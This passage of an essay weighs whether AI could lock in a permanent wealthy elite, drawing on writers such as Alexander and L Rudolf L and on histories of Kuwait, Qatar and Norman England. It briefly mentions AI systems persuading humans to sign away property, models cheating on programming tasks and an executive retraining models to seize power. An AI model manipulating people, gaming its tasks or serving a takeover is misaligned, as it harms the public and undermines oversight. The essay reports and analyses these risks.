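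Mowshowitz doubts the premise whether or not the law lets AI systems own things. He argues that if they can't own property, they will find it hard to trade, and the economy will work badly. If they can, they will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital without breaking any law. Humans would then have some wealth but no power, and he expects AI systems to take that wealth too eventually. The Crown took Aaron of Lincoln's estate for much the same reason.

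*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property lasts only as long as somebody powerful defends it. The Aztecs lost their gold once the Spanish arrived with better weapons. A superintelligence might not need force, since it could persuade people to sign their property away. Several AI systems might respect one another's claims because fighting would leave them worse off, but that arrangement would not include humans.

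One reader of the post answered with a result from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Two animals want the same territory, which is worth V, and a fight costs the loser C. Suppose most animals follow a convention: fight for a territory if you arrived first, and give way if you arrived second. Each arrives first half the time, so it gets V/2 on average and never has to fight. An animal that always fights gets the territory free half the time and has an even chance in a fight the other half, which gives it

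V/2 + (V − C)/4 = (3V − C)/4

Among animals that leave a territory to its owner, an aggressor does worse than the others whenever the loser of a fight loses more than the territory is worth. If the territory is worth 10 points and the loser of a fight loses 30, the aggressor averages 0 and the animals that follow the convention average 5. Respect for property can therefore arise without courts. But if the loser loses only 2 points, the aggressor averages 7, more than the others. By this reasoning, human property would be safe only if AI systems stood to lose more than they gained by taking it, perhaps because taking it would weaken a convention they needed among themselves.

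The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the same post that property might survive because nobody has time to replace it. AI companies publish instructions for how their models should behave, and he expects these to keep requiring models to serve users, obey the law and defer to some corporate board, probably with government members. If AI advances quickly from the level of a good remote worker to superintelligence, those instructions could carry over, and the officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich people with an interest in preserving the existing order. A chief executive who wanted to take over would have to replace the safety team with loyal people of equal skill and retrain every important model, probably over months, without anyone alerting the government.

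Other readers objected that current models do not reliably follow such documents, since they cheat on programming tasks. Alexander agreed that no current method is good enough. He claimed only that if humanity survives, it may be because this approach eventually worked.

Even then, shareholders might not be in charge. The people who write a model's instructions decide whom it obeys, and a small investor has no vote on that. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Alexander helped write, a small committee controls the AI systems and has more power than even the richest tycoons, whose money keeps its value but no longer buys the top position.

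Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more confident about existing institutions. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that markets under democratic government have survived despite similar predictions of crisis, and will remain the best approach even after transformative AI and the settlement of space. But those past successes all occurred in societies that needed human workers, so they are limited evidence about a society that doesn't.

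### Whether governments would need the owners

Property rights could also fail while humans were still in control. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti (2026) imagines the economy of about 2036 as a pyramid. AI systems and robots form the base and do all the work. The state is at the top because it enforces property rights and can therefore change them. The owners are a very thin layer in between. They don't run the companies, fight the wars or staff the government, so neither the machines nor the state depends on them.

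Borretti imagines a war in which the state wants the owners' factories and aircraft. The owners sue, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. Generals and members of Congress replace the board of an arms company, and the AI that runs the company keeps making missiles. Borretti considers the objection that countries that respect property do better than countries that confiscate it. He replies that this is true only because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds, whereas an obedient AI would carry on as before. Trammell and Patel use nearly the same reasoning to argue that taxing the rich would become easier.

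The officials would lose power next. They need sleep and have a fraction of the information available to their AI systems, so a state that waits for human decisions would lose to one that doesn't. Borretti expects competition between states to reduce presidents and generals to a ceremonial role and eventually leave every human without power.

Borretti says the weakest point of his argument is its assumption that the rich have much less political power than people suppose. If they already control the state, it will not expropriate them. The argument also requires the state to keep AI weapons out of private hands, but L Rudolf L expects the top AI companies to have power on the level of states. The second stage depends on rivalry between governments, so an enforceable agreement between the main powers could delay or prevent it. Borretti's argument is a good reason to doubt that shares alone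 would protect anyone, but it does not show that expropriation is the likely outcome.

### Whether AI companies would keep their profits

Competition mainly threatens people who own AI companies. If AI systems take over improving AI, companies with similar chips and data might end up with almost the same product. Customers would then choose the cheapest, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the computers. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of its profits. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded the goods that trains carried.

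Competition would erode AI companies' profits only if no company got far enough ahead to exploit its lead. A company that had the only AGI for a few months might earn an enormous sum, and it could also use its best systems to enter other industries before selling access to anyone else. Exclusive data or better chips would protect profits too. Even if AI companies' profits vanished, the money would go to customers and to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, minerals and power stations. Competition could therefore wipe out the new AI fortunes and still leave ownership in general very concentrated.

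### Alexander's case against the panic

Around New Year 2026, many well-off people in Silicon Valley worried that they had only a few years to get rich before AI trapped them in a "permanent underclass". Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks this fear. He describes rule by a few oligarchs as a narrow range of outcomes between total annihilation and unlimited abundance. Even under such rule, he writes, the worst case is owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

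He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and the range that would allow an oligarchy looks narrow partly because he assumes superintelligence. L Rudolf L's argument requires only AI that replaces most paid work. If AI stopped there for a few decades, neither extinction nor unlimited abundance would follow automatically, and an oligarchy would be more plausible.

In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander argues that if the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do today if charity and government together gave them 1 per cent of the wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. By his figures, Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. He also doubts that employees of AI companies would become a ruling class, because outsiders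 could already buy shares in Google when he wrote and, he thought, might soon be able to buy them in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Alexander accepts, however, that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the economy has grown 100-fold, and that this could last longer than their savings. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. At 3 per cent growth a year, 16 doublings take about 375 years, which is too late for anyone alive today. At 30 per cent they take about 42 years, and many older people would still not live to receive the gift.

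Alexander still considers oligarchy and coups by AI executives serious dangers because they would harm democracy and freedom. He advises people to work against both, since founding another software company would not get them into the oligarchy anyway.

### The dispute over "AI 2040"

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, its plan for a better outcome. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that each American receives an equal payment from the gains, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The group left its ideas about who should get which galaxies out of the main text because it feared they would put off policymakers in Washington.

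One critic disputed those ideas, which appear in an epilogue and a supplement. In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and can sell them for assets on Earth. People who were rich before AGI could therefore buy up other people's claims, which the epilogue describes as a tolerable flaw in a very good future. The critic objected that allowing these sales is a choice. Governments could ban the sale, long lease or mortgage of space claims, just as the law already forbids people to sell their organs and some trusts stop beneficiaries from signing away their future income. Governments could also distribute only the nearest resources now and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. The critic also worried that people who expect the distribution of wealth to become fixed when AGI arrives already have a reason to acquire as much as they can and to resist safety rules that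 might delay their gains.

Another reader doubted that the rich could afford to buy much. How much they could buy depends on the price. If ten billion people held one claim each and the rich had $200 trillion to spend, they could buy 2 per cent of the claims at $1 million each. At $10,000 each, they could buy every claim and have half their money left. Many people might sell at a low price because they would rather have a better house this year than a claim to a distant galaxy.

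A ban on sales would still leave some inequality, because some people would reinvest more of what their resources produced. But nobody's wealth could grow beyond the limits of their own claim, so the gap between high and low savers could not widen forever. The ban would also prevent trades that both sides wanted. One of the plan's writers replied in a discussion of *AI 2040* that the epilogue was only a sketch, and that humans should mostly leave such questions to AI systems once those systems are wise and trustworthy enough. He agreed that making them so might be very difficult.

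Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and make its advantage permanent. The solar system has about a billion times as much energy available as Earth receives from sunlight. An international agreement on who may claim what would have to come before any market in claims, because rules about selling would matter little if someone had already taken the resources.

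### Rich but permanently behind

Suppose one person has $25,000 and another has $25 million, and both fortunes grow 100-fold. The first person now has $2.5 million and can live very well, but the second has $2.5 billion and is still a thousand times richer. So an elite can be completely entrenched while everyone's standard of living rises. L Rudolf L's best case is a society like a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil.

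Mowshowitz would gladly accept such a bargain if he and his family had a thousand times their current wealth and did not age or die. He cites a research review that found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health. Patel, by contrast, finds it hard to justify a world in which the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page own galaxies, even if everyone else has an income of $10 million a year.

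L Rudolf L mainly objects that nobody without capital could change anything important. People could still compete for standing among their friends, but the larger structure of society would be fixed. Alexander grants that people might resent a neighbour whose moon will always be bigger than theirs, but he points out that wealth is only one source of status. The critic of the epilogue objects that wealth could also determine how long people live. Extra mansions soon stop adding much to a person's life, but if minds in the far future need energy to keep running, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

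Mowshowitz takes most seriously the objection that great wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to defend technology billionaires against this charge but now says that some have tilted elections, paid bribes for pardons and bought news media. High living standards would then be secure only as long as the people with power chose to pay for them. Mowshowitz expects the cost to be tiny compared with total wealth. But he calls the payments charity, even if they come through the tax system, because the recipients would have no way to insist on them.

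## Political power when rulers need few workers: the oil monarchies

According to the political argument, an AI elite could last because most people would have no way to insist on a share of the wealth. Governments share money and power partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and partly because they fear what people would do otherwise. AI could do the work and the fighting and supply the revenue. Politicians and owners would then need and fear the population less, so they could stop sharing.

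The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar grew rich from oil while needing little labour or tax from their subjects. No country has had a fully automated economy, so these two monarchies are only a partial test of the argument.

### Why elites gave people the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. Industrial workers lived close together and could organise, so in a bad year they could threaten to overthrow the elite. The elite could promise them money, but workers had good reason to expect the payments to stop once the unrest ended. The vote made the promise believable, because workers could then choose redistribution in quiet years too.

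A simplified version of their model shows when money alone is enough. Suppose the elite pays workers only in years when they are able to revolt. The payments keep the peace if

T × (1 − β + β·q) ≥ R

T is the most the elite can pay in one year, and R is what workers would gain each year from a successful revolt, after its costs. q is the chance that workers can revolt in any given year, and β is the value they put on next year's money relative to this year's. Let T be 40, R be 15 and β be 0.95. If workers can revolt in one year out of five, the left side is 9.6, which is less than R, so payments will not prevent a revolt and the elite has to share power or fight. If they can revolt every second year, the left side is 21, which is more than R, so payments are enough.

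Workers who threaten revolution only occasionally can win the vote, even though a constant threat may get them only money. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

If automated soldiers and police made revolt hopeless, R would fall to zero and the elite could keep the peace without giving the public anything. Trammell and Patel acknowledge the worry that a robotic army would obey a ruling elite that had no popular support. But the formula describes an elite that has not yet extended the vote to everyone else. In an existing democracy, the elite would have to take the vote away or get around it.

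### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, build on L Rudolf L's essay about capital after AGI. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools, roads and courts. A company that is short of engineers offers them shares and free laundry. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, spending on people would no longer pay for itself.

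Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, but if AI companies paid most of the tax, rich democracies would start to resemble oil states. Customer demand for human workers might not help much. Parents may well want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to pay for the school.

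Feudal lords gave their peasants little but needed them alive and working. L Rudolf L points out that a state with labour-replacing AI would not need its people to work or even to stay alive. They also couldn't pressure it by striking or by promising that money spent on them now would make the country stronger in ten years.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes the same change as the end of a mutual dependence between capital and labour that has lasted throughout history. He argues that elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. The power to strike could also pass from workers to companies, because a company whose AI ran much of a country's economy could halt that economy by cutting off access. He illustrates how quickly a group can lose its standing with the samurai, expert swordsmen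 who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Growth might not surge in this scenario, and GDP could shrink. His argument about dependence applies even if no single AI company dominates the market, because many competing owners could all stop needing workers.

### Elections that no longer decide much

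An elite could hold power without abolishing elections. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might happen on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In her scenario, parties use AI systems to help choose their candidates, and the systems favour people whom the big technology companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the nicest handouts. Voters get richer and accept the arrangement, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else reads and believes.

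Hadshar thinks AI makes this possible mainly because large projects would no longer need many people's cooperation. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to run a project of that size now has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, which a small group with a large AI workforce would not need to do.

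Fast growth would also make elections a weaker check. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year nearly triples over a four-year term, so voters would be judging decisions whose effects they could no longer reverse. Hadshar lists several forces that could work against the concentration of power. Competition could keep strong models in many hands, AI could make it easier to find out what citizens want, and people who are powerful today would fight to stay powerful. She also says she would worry much less about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its current level.

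Her scenario is more plausible than one in which the government abandons its people, because most voters would have no obvious moment to object. It also has a rough precedent in the oil monarchies, where rulers have paid for their citizens' material comfort while keeping the main decisions for themselves.

### How Kuwait's rulers stopped needing the merchants

Kuwait began in the early eighteenth century as a settlement of families who lived by fishing, pearl-diving and trade. By mid-century they had chosen the Al Sabah family to handle politics and security. According to *The merchant elite and parliamentary politics in Kuwait* (Nosova, 2016), the ruler lived on customs duties, taxes and loans from the merchants, and had to consult the leading families even about war and peace. In 1756 a Dutch official described the government as "an oligarchy of heads of families".

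The merchants could also leave. After Sheikh Mubarak raised customs duties several times between 1905 and 1908, three of the leading pearl traders and brokers moved to Qatar and Bahrain in 1909. Merchants who left could take many of the pearl-divers with them, and the ruler would lose much of his income. Mubarak cancelled his new taxes and wrote personally to the three merchants to invite them back, and Kuwaiti merchants never used the threat of leaving again.

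A later ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, signed an oil concession in 1934 and began to receive regular payments before anyone had found oil. He kept up to 80 per cent of the money and left about 10 per cent for the rest of his family. In 1938 the leading families elected a legislative assembly of fifteen men, most of them merchants, headed by a rival from Ahmad's own family. The assembly reformed the courts, finances, schools and health care. Ahmad dissolved it after six months, when it tried to take control of the oil concessions.

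Oil exports began in 1946, delayed by the war. In 1951 a new agreement gave Kuwait half of the oil income, and the state's oil revenue rose from 7.5 million Kuwaiti dinars that year to 34.85 million in 1952. The ruler's relatives took over much of the spending. His half-brother Fahad ran the municipality and the health department, and from 1952 also headed the Development Board. An uncle headed the military. By 1956 members of the family also dominated the main executive committees.

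The political scientist Michael Herb sees such appointments as a bargain within the ruling family. In exchange for cooperating with the ruler, his relatives get government posts and a say in who rules, and they can remove a ruler who ignores them. Such an elite can survive a bad ruler without losing power to outsiders. Qatar had four emirs between independence in 1971 and 2017, all from the Al Thani family. Two of them lost the throne in coups and one stepped down (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

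The merchants lost at first but soon began to share in the oil wealth. In the early 1950s the Kuwaiti government bought land at inflated prices, partly to distribute that wealth. The ruling family received over 60 per cent of the payments in 1951–53. Merchants were 15 per cent of the beneficiaries in 1953, 48 per cent in 1954 and 79 per cent in 1961. Between 1952 and 1982 they received 783 million dinars from the scheme, more than twice as much as the ruling family. A 1960 law required foreign companies to work through a Kuwaiti agent or a partner who owned at least 51 per cent. The ruler also paid his relatives allowances to keep them out of business.

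*State formation and oil* (Crystal, 1990) describes the result in Kuwait and Qatar as a tacit trade "of wealth for formal power". The merchants stopped pressing their claims to govern, and the rulers let them grow rich. The main steps in this trade came fairly quickly in Kuwait.

| Step in Kuwait | Year | Years after exports began |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler signs the first oil concession | 1934 | 12 before |
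| A relative of the ruler heads the Development Board | 1952 | 6 |
| Merchants make up about half of those paid for land | 1954 | 8 |
| The ruling family dominates the main executive bodies | 1956 | 10 |
| A law protects merchants from foreign competitors | 1960 | 14 |

By this count, the ruling family took about ten years of oil exports to fill the top government posts. But the Al Sabah had already ruled Kuwait for nearly two centuries when the oil money came, so the ten years show how long an established ruler took to turn new money into control of the government. Kuwait offers little evidence about how long it would take a newcomer, such as the head of an AI company, who would start without a throne, an army or relatives in office.

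The merchants' loss of power is closer to what writers on AI have in mind. Before oil, merchants had power because the ruler needed income from them, and that power shrank when he had another source. Many merchants became much richer, but their wealth now depended on state contracts, state land purchases and laws that the state could change.

### What citizens received and migrants did not

Herb's *The Wages of Oil* reports that citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates receive free health care and free education through university. The state also subsidises their water and electricity, gives couples grants when they marry, and provides large grants or interest-free loans for housing. Most citizens who work for a wage have government jobs, and the government sets their pay, usually at a high level.

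Foreigners do most private-sector work, at market wages. They make up roughly two-thirds of Kuwait's population and nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's. They have almost no route to citizenship, and their right to stay has usually depended on an employer's sponsorship.

The rulers of the oil monarchies were generous to citizens, whose labour mattered much less than that of migrants, and gave the migrants who built the cities a wage and a temporary visa. This is close to the opposite of what the simplest version of the intelligence curse predicts, which is that governments look after the people whose work they need. Migrants were indispensable as a group, but work gives people political power only if they can withhold it together. That was hard for migrants because employers could replace any one of them and the state could deport anyone who organised a protest.

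Drago and Laine discuss one explanation for why the rulers paid citizens so much. It comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

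Eibl and Hertog expect autocrats to keep oil money for themselves unless they fear a revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's formula, in which a lasting threat can lead rulers to give people money without giving them the vote.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI. A ruler who pays people because he fears them can stop paying when he no longer does, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might remove that fear permanently. The history of oil monarchies can't show whether they are right, because every oil monarch so far has relied on human soldiers and police, who have families and can change sides.

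### Why Kuwait kept getting its parliament back

Kuwait has had one of the most assertive parliaments in the region, which suggests that oil money did not buy political silence there. Nosova disputes the idea that Kuwait's merchants left politics. In the 1950s many of them gave money and protection to an Arab nationalist movement that wanted an elected assembly. Kuwait held elections in 1958, but the authorities demanded that three of the winners resign, and the whole assembly resigned in protest before it had met. In 1959 about 20,000 people gathered in the streets and heard a speech against the ruling family. The government closed clubs, societies and newspapers.

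Two years later the ruler agreed to an assembly after all. Kuwait had just become independent, and Iraq had claimed it as a province. The ruler needed support at home and recognition abroad, and Nosova reports that some of the Arab governments he approached criticised Kuwait for having no representative body. Herb thinks the Iraqi threat was the decisive reason. The reference series Country Studies likewise describes the assembly as a way to widen consensus and make the family's rule more legitimate in response to that threat.

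Almost half of the 20 members of the assembly that drafted the constitution came from merchant families. The new National Assembly could question ministers, propose laws and supervise the state's finances, and its first speaker was a merchant. But only a small group of adult male citizens could vote. Women could not vote until 2005, and migrants still cannot.

Kuwait's ruling family interfered with the parliament when it became inconvenient. In 1965 members refused to ratify an agreement with the oil companies, and the government rigged the next election, in 1967. The emir dissolved the assembly in 1976, after members had tried to question the regulation of the stock market and state finances, and again in 1986. It returned in 1981 and in 1992. The second return came after Iraq had occupied the country and the exiled ruling family had again needed its citizens' support. The assembly was dissolved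 several more times in the 2000s. In May 2024 the emir suspended parts of the constitution and closed the parliament for up to four years.

Kuwait's merchants gave up running the government, but many continued to use elections to influence contracts and economic policy, so Crystal's bargain describes the executive better than the parliament. Kuwait's rulers also needed their citizens for something other than work and taxes, because a small state with a stronger neighbour needs people who will assert its right to exist. An AI-rich government might need its people for the same reason, though a large country with automated defences would need them less than Kuwait did.

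Qatar had no comparable parliament. It held its first national legislative election in 2021, for 30 of the 45 seats in an advisory council. That was 72 years after its oil exports began, and in 2024 it abolished those elections by referendum. On this evidence, oil money did not force the two countries into the same kind of politics. What their rulers had to concede depended a good deal on how well organised the merchants had been before oil and on what threatened the state afterwards.

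### The dispute over oil and autocracy

In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested that governments with oil can keep taxes low, spend more on patronage and pay for stronger security forces.

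Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing countries with and without oil could mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already undemocratic before it had oil. They instead followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They generally found no such decline, and in some tests more resource income went with more democracy.

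Comparing a country only with its own past can miss a resource curse. Suppose two neighbouring autocracies both score 2 out of 10 for democracy. One finds oil and stays at 2, while the other has none and rises to 8. The oil country's score has not changed, so this method shows no curse, yet oil may be why the score did not rise. Haber and Menaldo therefore also compared oil countries with others in their region that had little resource income, and still found no general curse.

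In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen argued that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so rulers gained less from it. Governments then took over the industry and prices rose. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely from about that time. Kuwait fits this account. Its government finished taking over the Kuwait Oil Company in 1975, and the emir dissolved parliament for the first time a year later.

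Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also consider whether the curse exists only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew into industrial powers partly on income from natural resources and stayed democratic. The case for a general law is weak, but there is reasonable evidence that since the 1970s oil has helped existing autocrats to survive. That is worrying for the large majority of people who live outside liberal democracies (L Rudolf L puts the share who live in one at about 13 per cent). The finding is much weaker evidence on whether a democracy would lose its freedom if AI made its government rich.

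### Democracies that found oil

Norway is the usual counterexample, because it grew rich from oil without a family of oil barons taking over the country. When drillers found a large oilfield there in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. The state taxed oil profits heavily and put much of the money into a public fund. When Drago and Laine wrote, the fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

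Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Democracy can still fail in a country with oil, as it did in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner observe that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy there. After 1999, an elected government with the same oil revenue dismantled that democracy.

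A more recent test is Guyana, where oil production began in December 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll treat it as a most-likely case, meaning that the resource curse should appear there if it appears anywhere. The governing coalition lost an election the following March and handed over power after a five-month dispute about the count. The handover is encouraging, but Kuwait's first parliament also looked encouraging in its early years.

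Norway resembles L Rudolf L's best case for AI in many ways, but it has always needed its workers. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, and most of the rest comes from people and firms in an ordinary economy. Norwegians could still go on strike, and the government still gained from educating them. Norway's success is good evidence that strong institutions can control a large windfall. It doesn't show whether they could do so if voters had nothing to offer except their votes, because no oil democracy has been in that position.

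Oil companies also could not move Norway's oilfields abroad to avoid its taxes. AI companies could build new data centres elsewhere, so even a government with equally good institutions might find Norway's approach harder to copy.

### Power without work

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without doing valuable work. They write that real power may come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and the ability to destroy can be widely spread even when useful work is not. For example, AI might let many more people make biological weapons. A worker who blackmailed the rich with a virus would be breaking the law, but Trammell and Patel regard that as a political fact, not a technological one. They don't want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they hope that with some imagination a society could give people enough power to demand a say in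 its laws.

They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When most jobs became sedentary, people started going to the gym. Similarly, a society might have to deliberately create the political power that its people once had because of their jobs.

Military history gives the idea some support. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could be armed with it. Iron was cheap enough to arm whole infantries, and power then spread more widely. If the decisive weapons of the AI era are large data centres and fleets of expensive robots, they will favour a small elite as bronze did. Cheap drones could instead spread power more widely.

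However, threatening to release a deadly virus would be a poor replacement for a strike. A strike needs the agreement of many people, does limited damage and ends when the two sides settle. One person could threaten to release a virus, so this kind of power would go to the most reckless people rather than the majority. Such threats would also give governments a strong reason to build the surveillance that Drago and Laine fear.

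Kuwait suggests that less violent disruption can work, but not reliably. The 1959 protest led first to a crackdown. The assembly came only when a foreign threat gave the ruler his own reason to want popular support.

Trammell and Patel also reply that redistribution should become easier under full automation for as long as democracy lasts. They would redistribute capital as well as income, to keep real power widely spread. L Rudolf L, too, considers democracy the best safeguard, and wants people to secure lasting commitments from the state while they still have leverage.

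Evidence from the oil countries supports his point about timing. Norway had democratic control over its government more than sixty years before it found oil. When Kuwait's merchants tried to take control of the oil concessions in 1938, the ruler had been receiving payments for about four years and could afford to refuse.

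## Norman England after 1066

Unlike Kuwait's ruling family, which already governed the country when the oil money came, England's Norman elite came from outside. Duke William of Normandy invaded in 1066, defeated King Harold at Hastings and took the throne. Within twenty years, his followers had replaced almost the whole landholding class. Land was the main source of wealth, and lordship over it brought authority over the people who lived there, so the new landholders also became rulers.

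### What Domesday Book records

Domesday Book, a survey William's officials made in 1086, covers England south of the River Tees and lists about 29,000 pieces of property. For most, it records a yearly value and who held the property in 1066, before the invasion, and in 1086.

These holders share only about 1,800 personal names, so two entries under one name could be one person or two. Baxter and Lewis (2019), in *Domesday Book and the transformation of English landed society, 1066–86*, use ten criteria to tell them apart, including how rare the name is, how close together the estates are and who held them afterwards. For example, a woman called Eadgifu held Crewkerne in Somerset, worth £62 10s. a year. Her name was very common, but the manor was an old royal estate and one of a group that William took from Earl Godwine's family, so she was almost certainly Godwine's daughter and King Harold's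 sister.

Baxter and Lewis grade their identifications of landholders from A (certain) to F (an informed guess). They have written full profiles of about 1,100 people who held land before the conquest, and their work on the rest is provisional. The counts of small landholders could therefore change, but the richest landholders held most of the land and are the easiest to identify.

The table groups their figures into broader bands. For 1086, it counts land under the tenant who held it, not the lord above him.

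| Yearly value of land | Holders in 1066 | Share of all land by value | Holders in 1086 | Share of all land by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The king | 1 | 12% | 1 | 21% |
| £750 or more | 7 | 14% | 6 | 7% |
| £100 to £750 | 79 | 28% | 111 | 34% |
| £10 to £100 | 570 | 22% | 721 | 25% |
| £1 to £10 | 3,590 | 14% | 2,279 | 10% |
| Under £1, or unnamed | 34,044 | 10% | 4,217 | 2% |

England was already very unequal before the Normans came, with 63 people holding half the land by value. The conquest doubled the value of the king's own estates and halved the share of the very greatest lords, while the lords below them gained. Free peasants lost the most. Most of them stayed on as dependants of a lord and were no longer counted as landholders in the Domesday survey.

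The total value of the land rose only from about £71,000 to £77,000 in these twenty years. The new elite therefore rose by taking existing wealth, with very little contribution from economic growth.

### How the Normans took the land

William treated Harold as a usurper and confiscated the land of the men who had fought for Harold at Hastings. Other English lords kept theirs at first, but William confiscated more after rebellions in the late 1060s and 1075, some led by earls. His army laid waste to much of the north, and the value of land in Yorkshire fell by two-thirds between 1066 and 1086.

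According to *The Transfer of Title*, a study of how estates changed hands, the Normans had dispossessed almost the entire native ruling class by 1075. The new elite therefore took about nine years to form, and at most twenty, based on the survey.

One reason for this speed may be that the new lords could take over existing legal rights. In the simplest case, William gave a follower all the lands of one English lord, with every right and duty that lord had held on the day King Edward died in January 1066, so the follower did not need a separate grant for each manor. *The Transfer of Title* argues that such grants also covered the manors of lesser men who had held land under the English lord. This could explain how Roger de Bully in Nottinghamshire succeeded at least 55 people, some of whom had held tiny plots that the king can hardly have known about.

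The historian Robin Fleming thinks only about a tenth of the great estates passed in this way. In her view, William granted many of the others as blocks of territory, and some Normans seized what they wanted. Baxter and Lewis find 26 major landholders who got more than half their land, by value, from a single predecessor. One of these, Geoffrey de Mandeville, still had 218 predecessors in all. They conclude that the Normans broke up most English lordships and put the pieces together differently, though the record of who was whose lord in 1066 is too patchy for a definite answer.

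Where William feared attack, he put defence before old boundaries. He divided Sussex into large blocks, each supporting a castle, and placed other compact lordships along the coast and the borders. Elsewhere most great lords held estates scattered among those of many neighbours, so few could dominate a whole county. The revolts also made William distrust earls, so he appointed fewer and gave them smaller areas. Much of their authority passed to sheriffs, most of whom were now major barons.

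By 1086 William had assigned nine-tenths of the land by value to about 150 people, who held it directly from him and granted roughly a third of it to tenants of their own. Baxter and Lewis suggest that he gave land according to how close people were to him. Their best evidence is that the men who most often witnessed his charters also tended to be the richest. They also connect the figure of 150 to the psychologist Robin Dunbar's theory that people can manage a social circle of about that size, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since a cut-off of 80 or 95 per cent of the land would have given a different number.

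All these people held their land from the Crown. When one of them died, his estate returned to the king until the heir had agreed a price for it. In the accounts of William's son Henry I, about a third of royal income came from these payments and related rights, such as control over wardships and marriages. Domesday Book helped officials collect this money. It also confirmed the new owners' titles and remained the highest authority on landholding throughout the Middle Ages.

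The barons were therefore secure against the English but much less secure against the king. In 1082 William imprisoned his own half-brother, Bishop Odo of Bayeux, one of the richest men in England, and by 1086 Odo's estates were under royal control. No law reserved great estates for the families of 1066. A king could ruin an old family and raise a new one, so Norman England has a very short formation time but no clear closure time.

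### Who survived

Baxter and Lewis count about 1,612 English landholders in 1086, who held 8 per cent of the land by value. They follow William's laws in classing anyone who had lived in England under King Edward as English, so their count includes Bishop Osbern of Exeter, a Norman who had come over as Edward's chaplain. The historian Hugh Thomas had earlier estimated the English share at about 4 per cent.

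None of the six richest lords in 1086 was English, even by this broad definition. Of the 111 in the next band, with land worth between £100 and £750, about a dozen were English, and nine of these were clergy, such as Bishop Wulfstan of Worcester. The clergy held their land through their office and could not leave it to a family, so their survival did little to preserve an English aristocracy. The richest English layman was Edward of Salisbury, who had inherited estates from his mother and kept land worth £482 a year.

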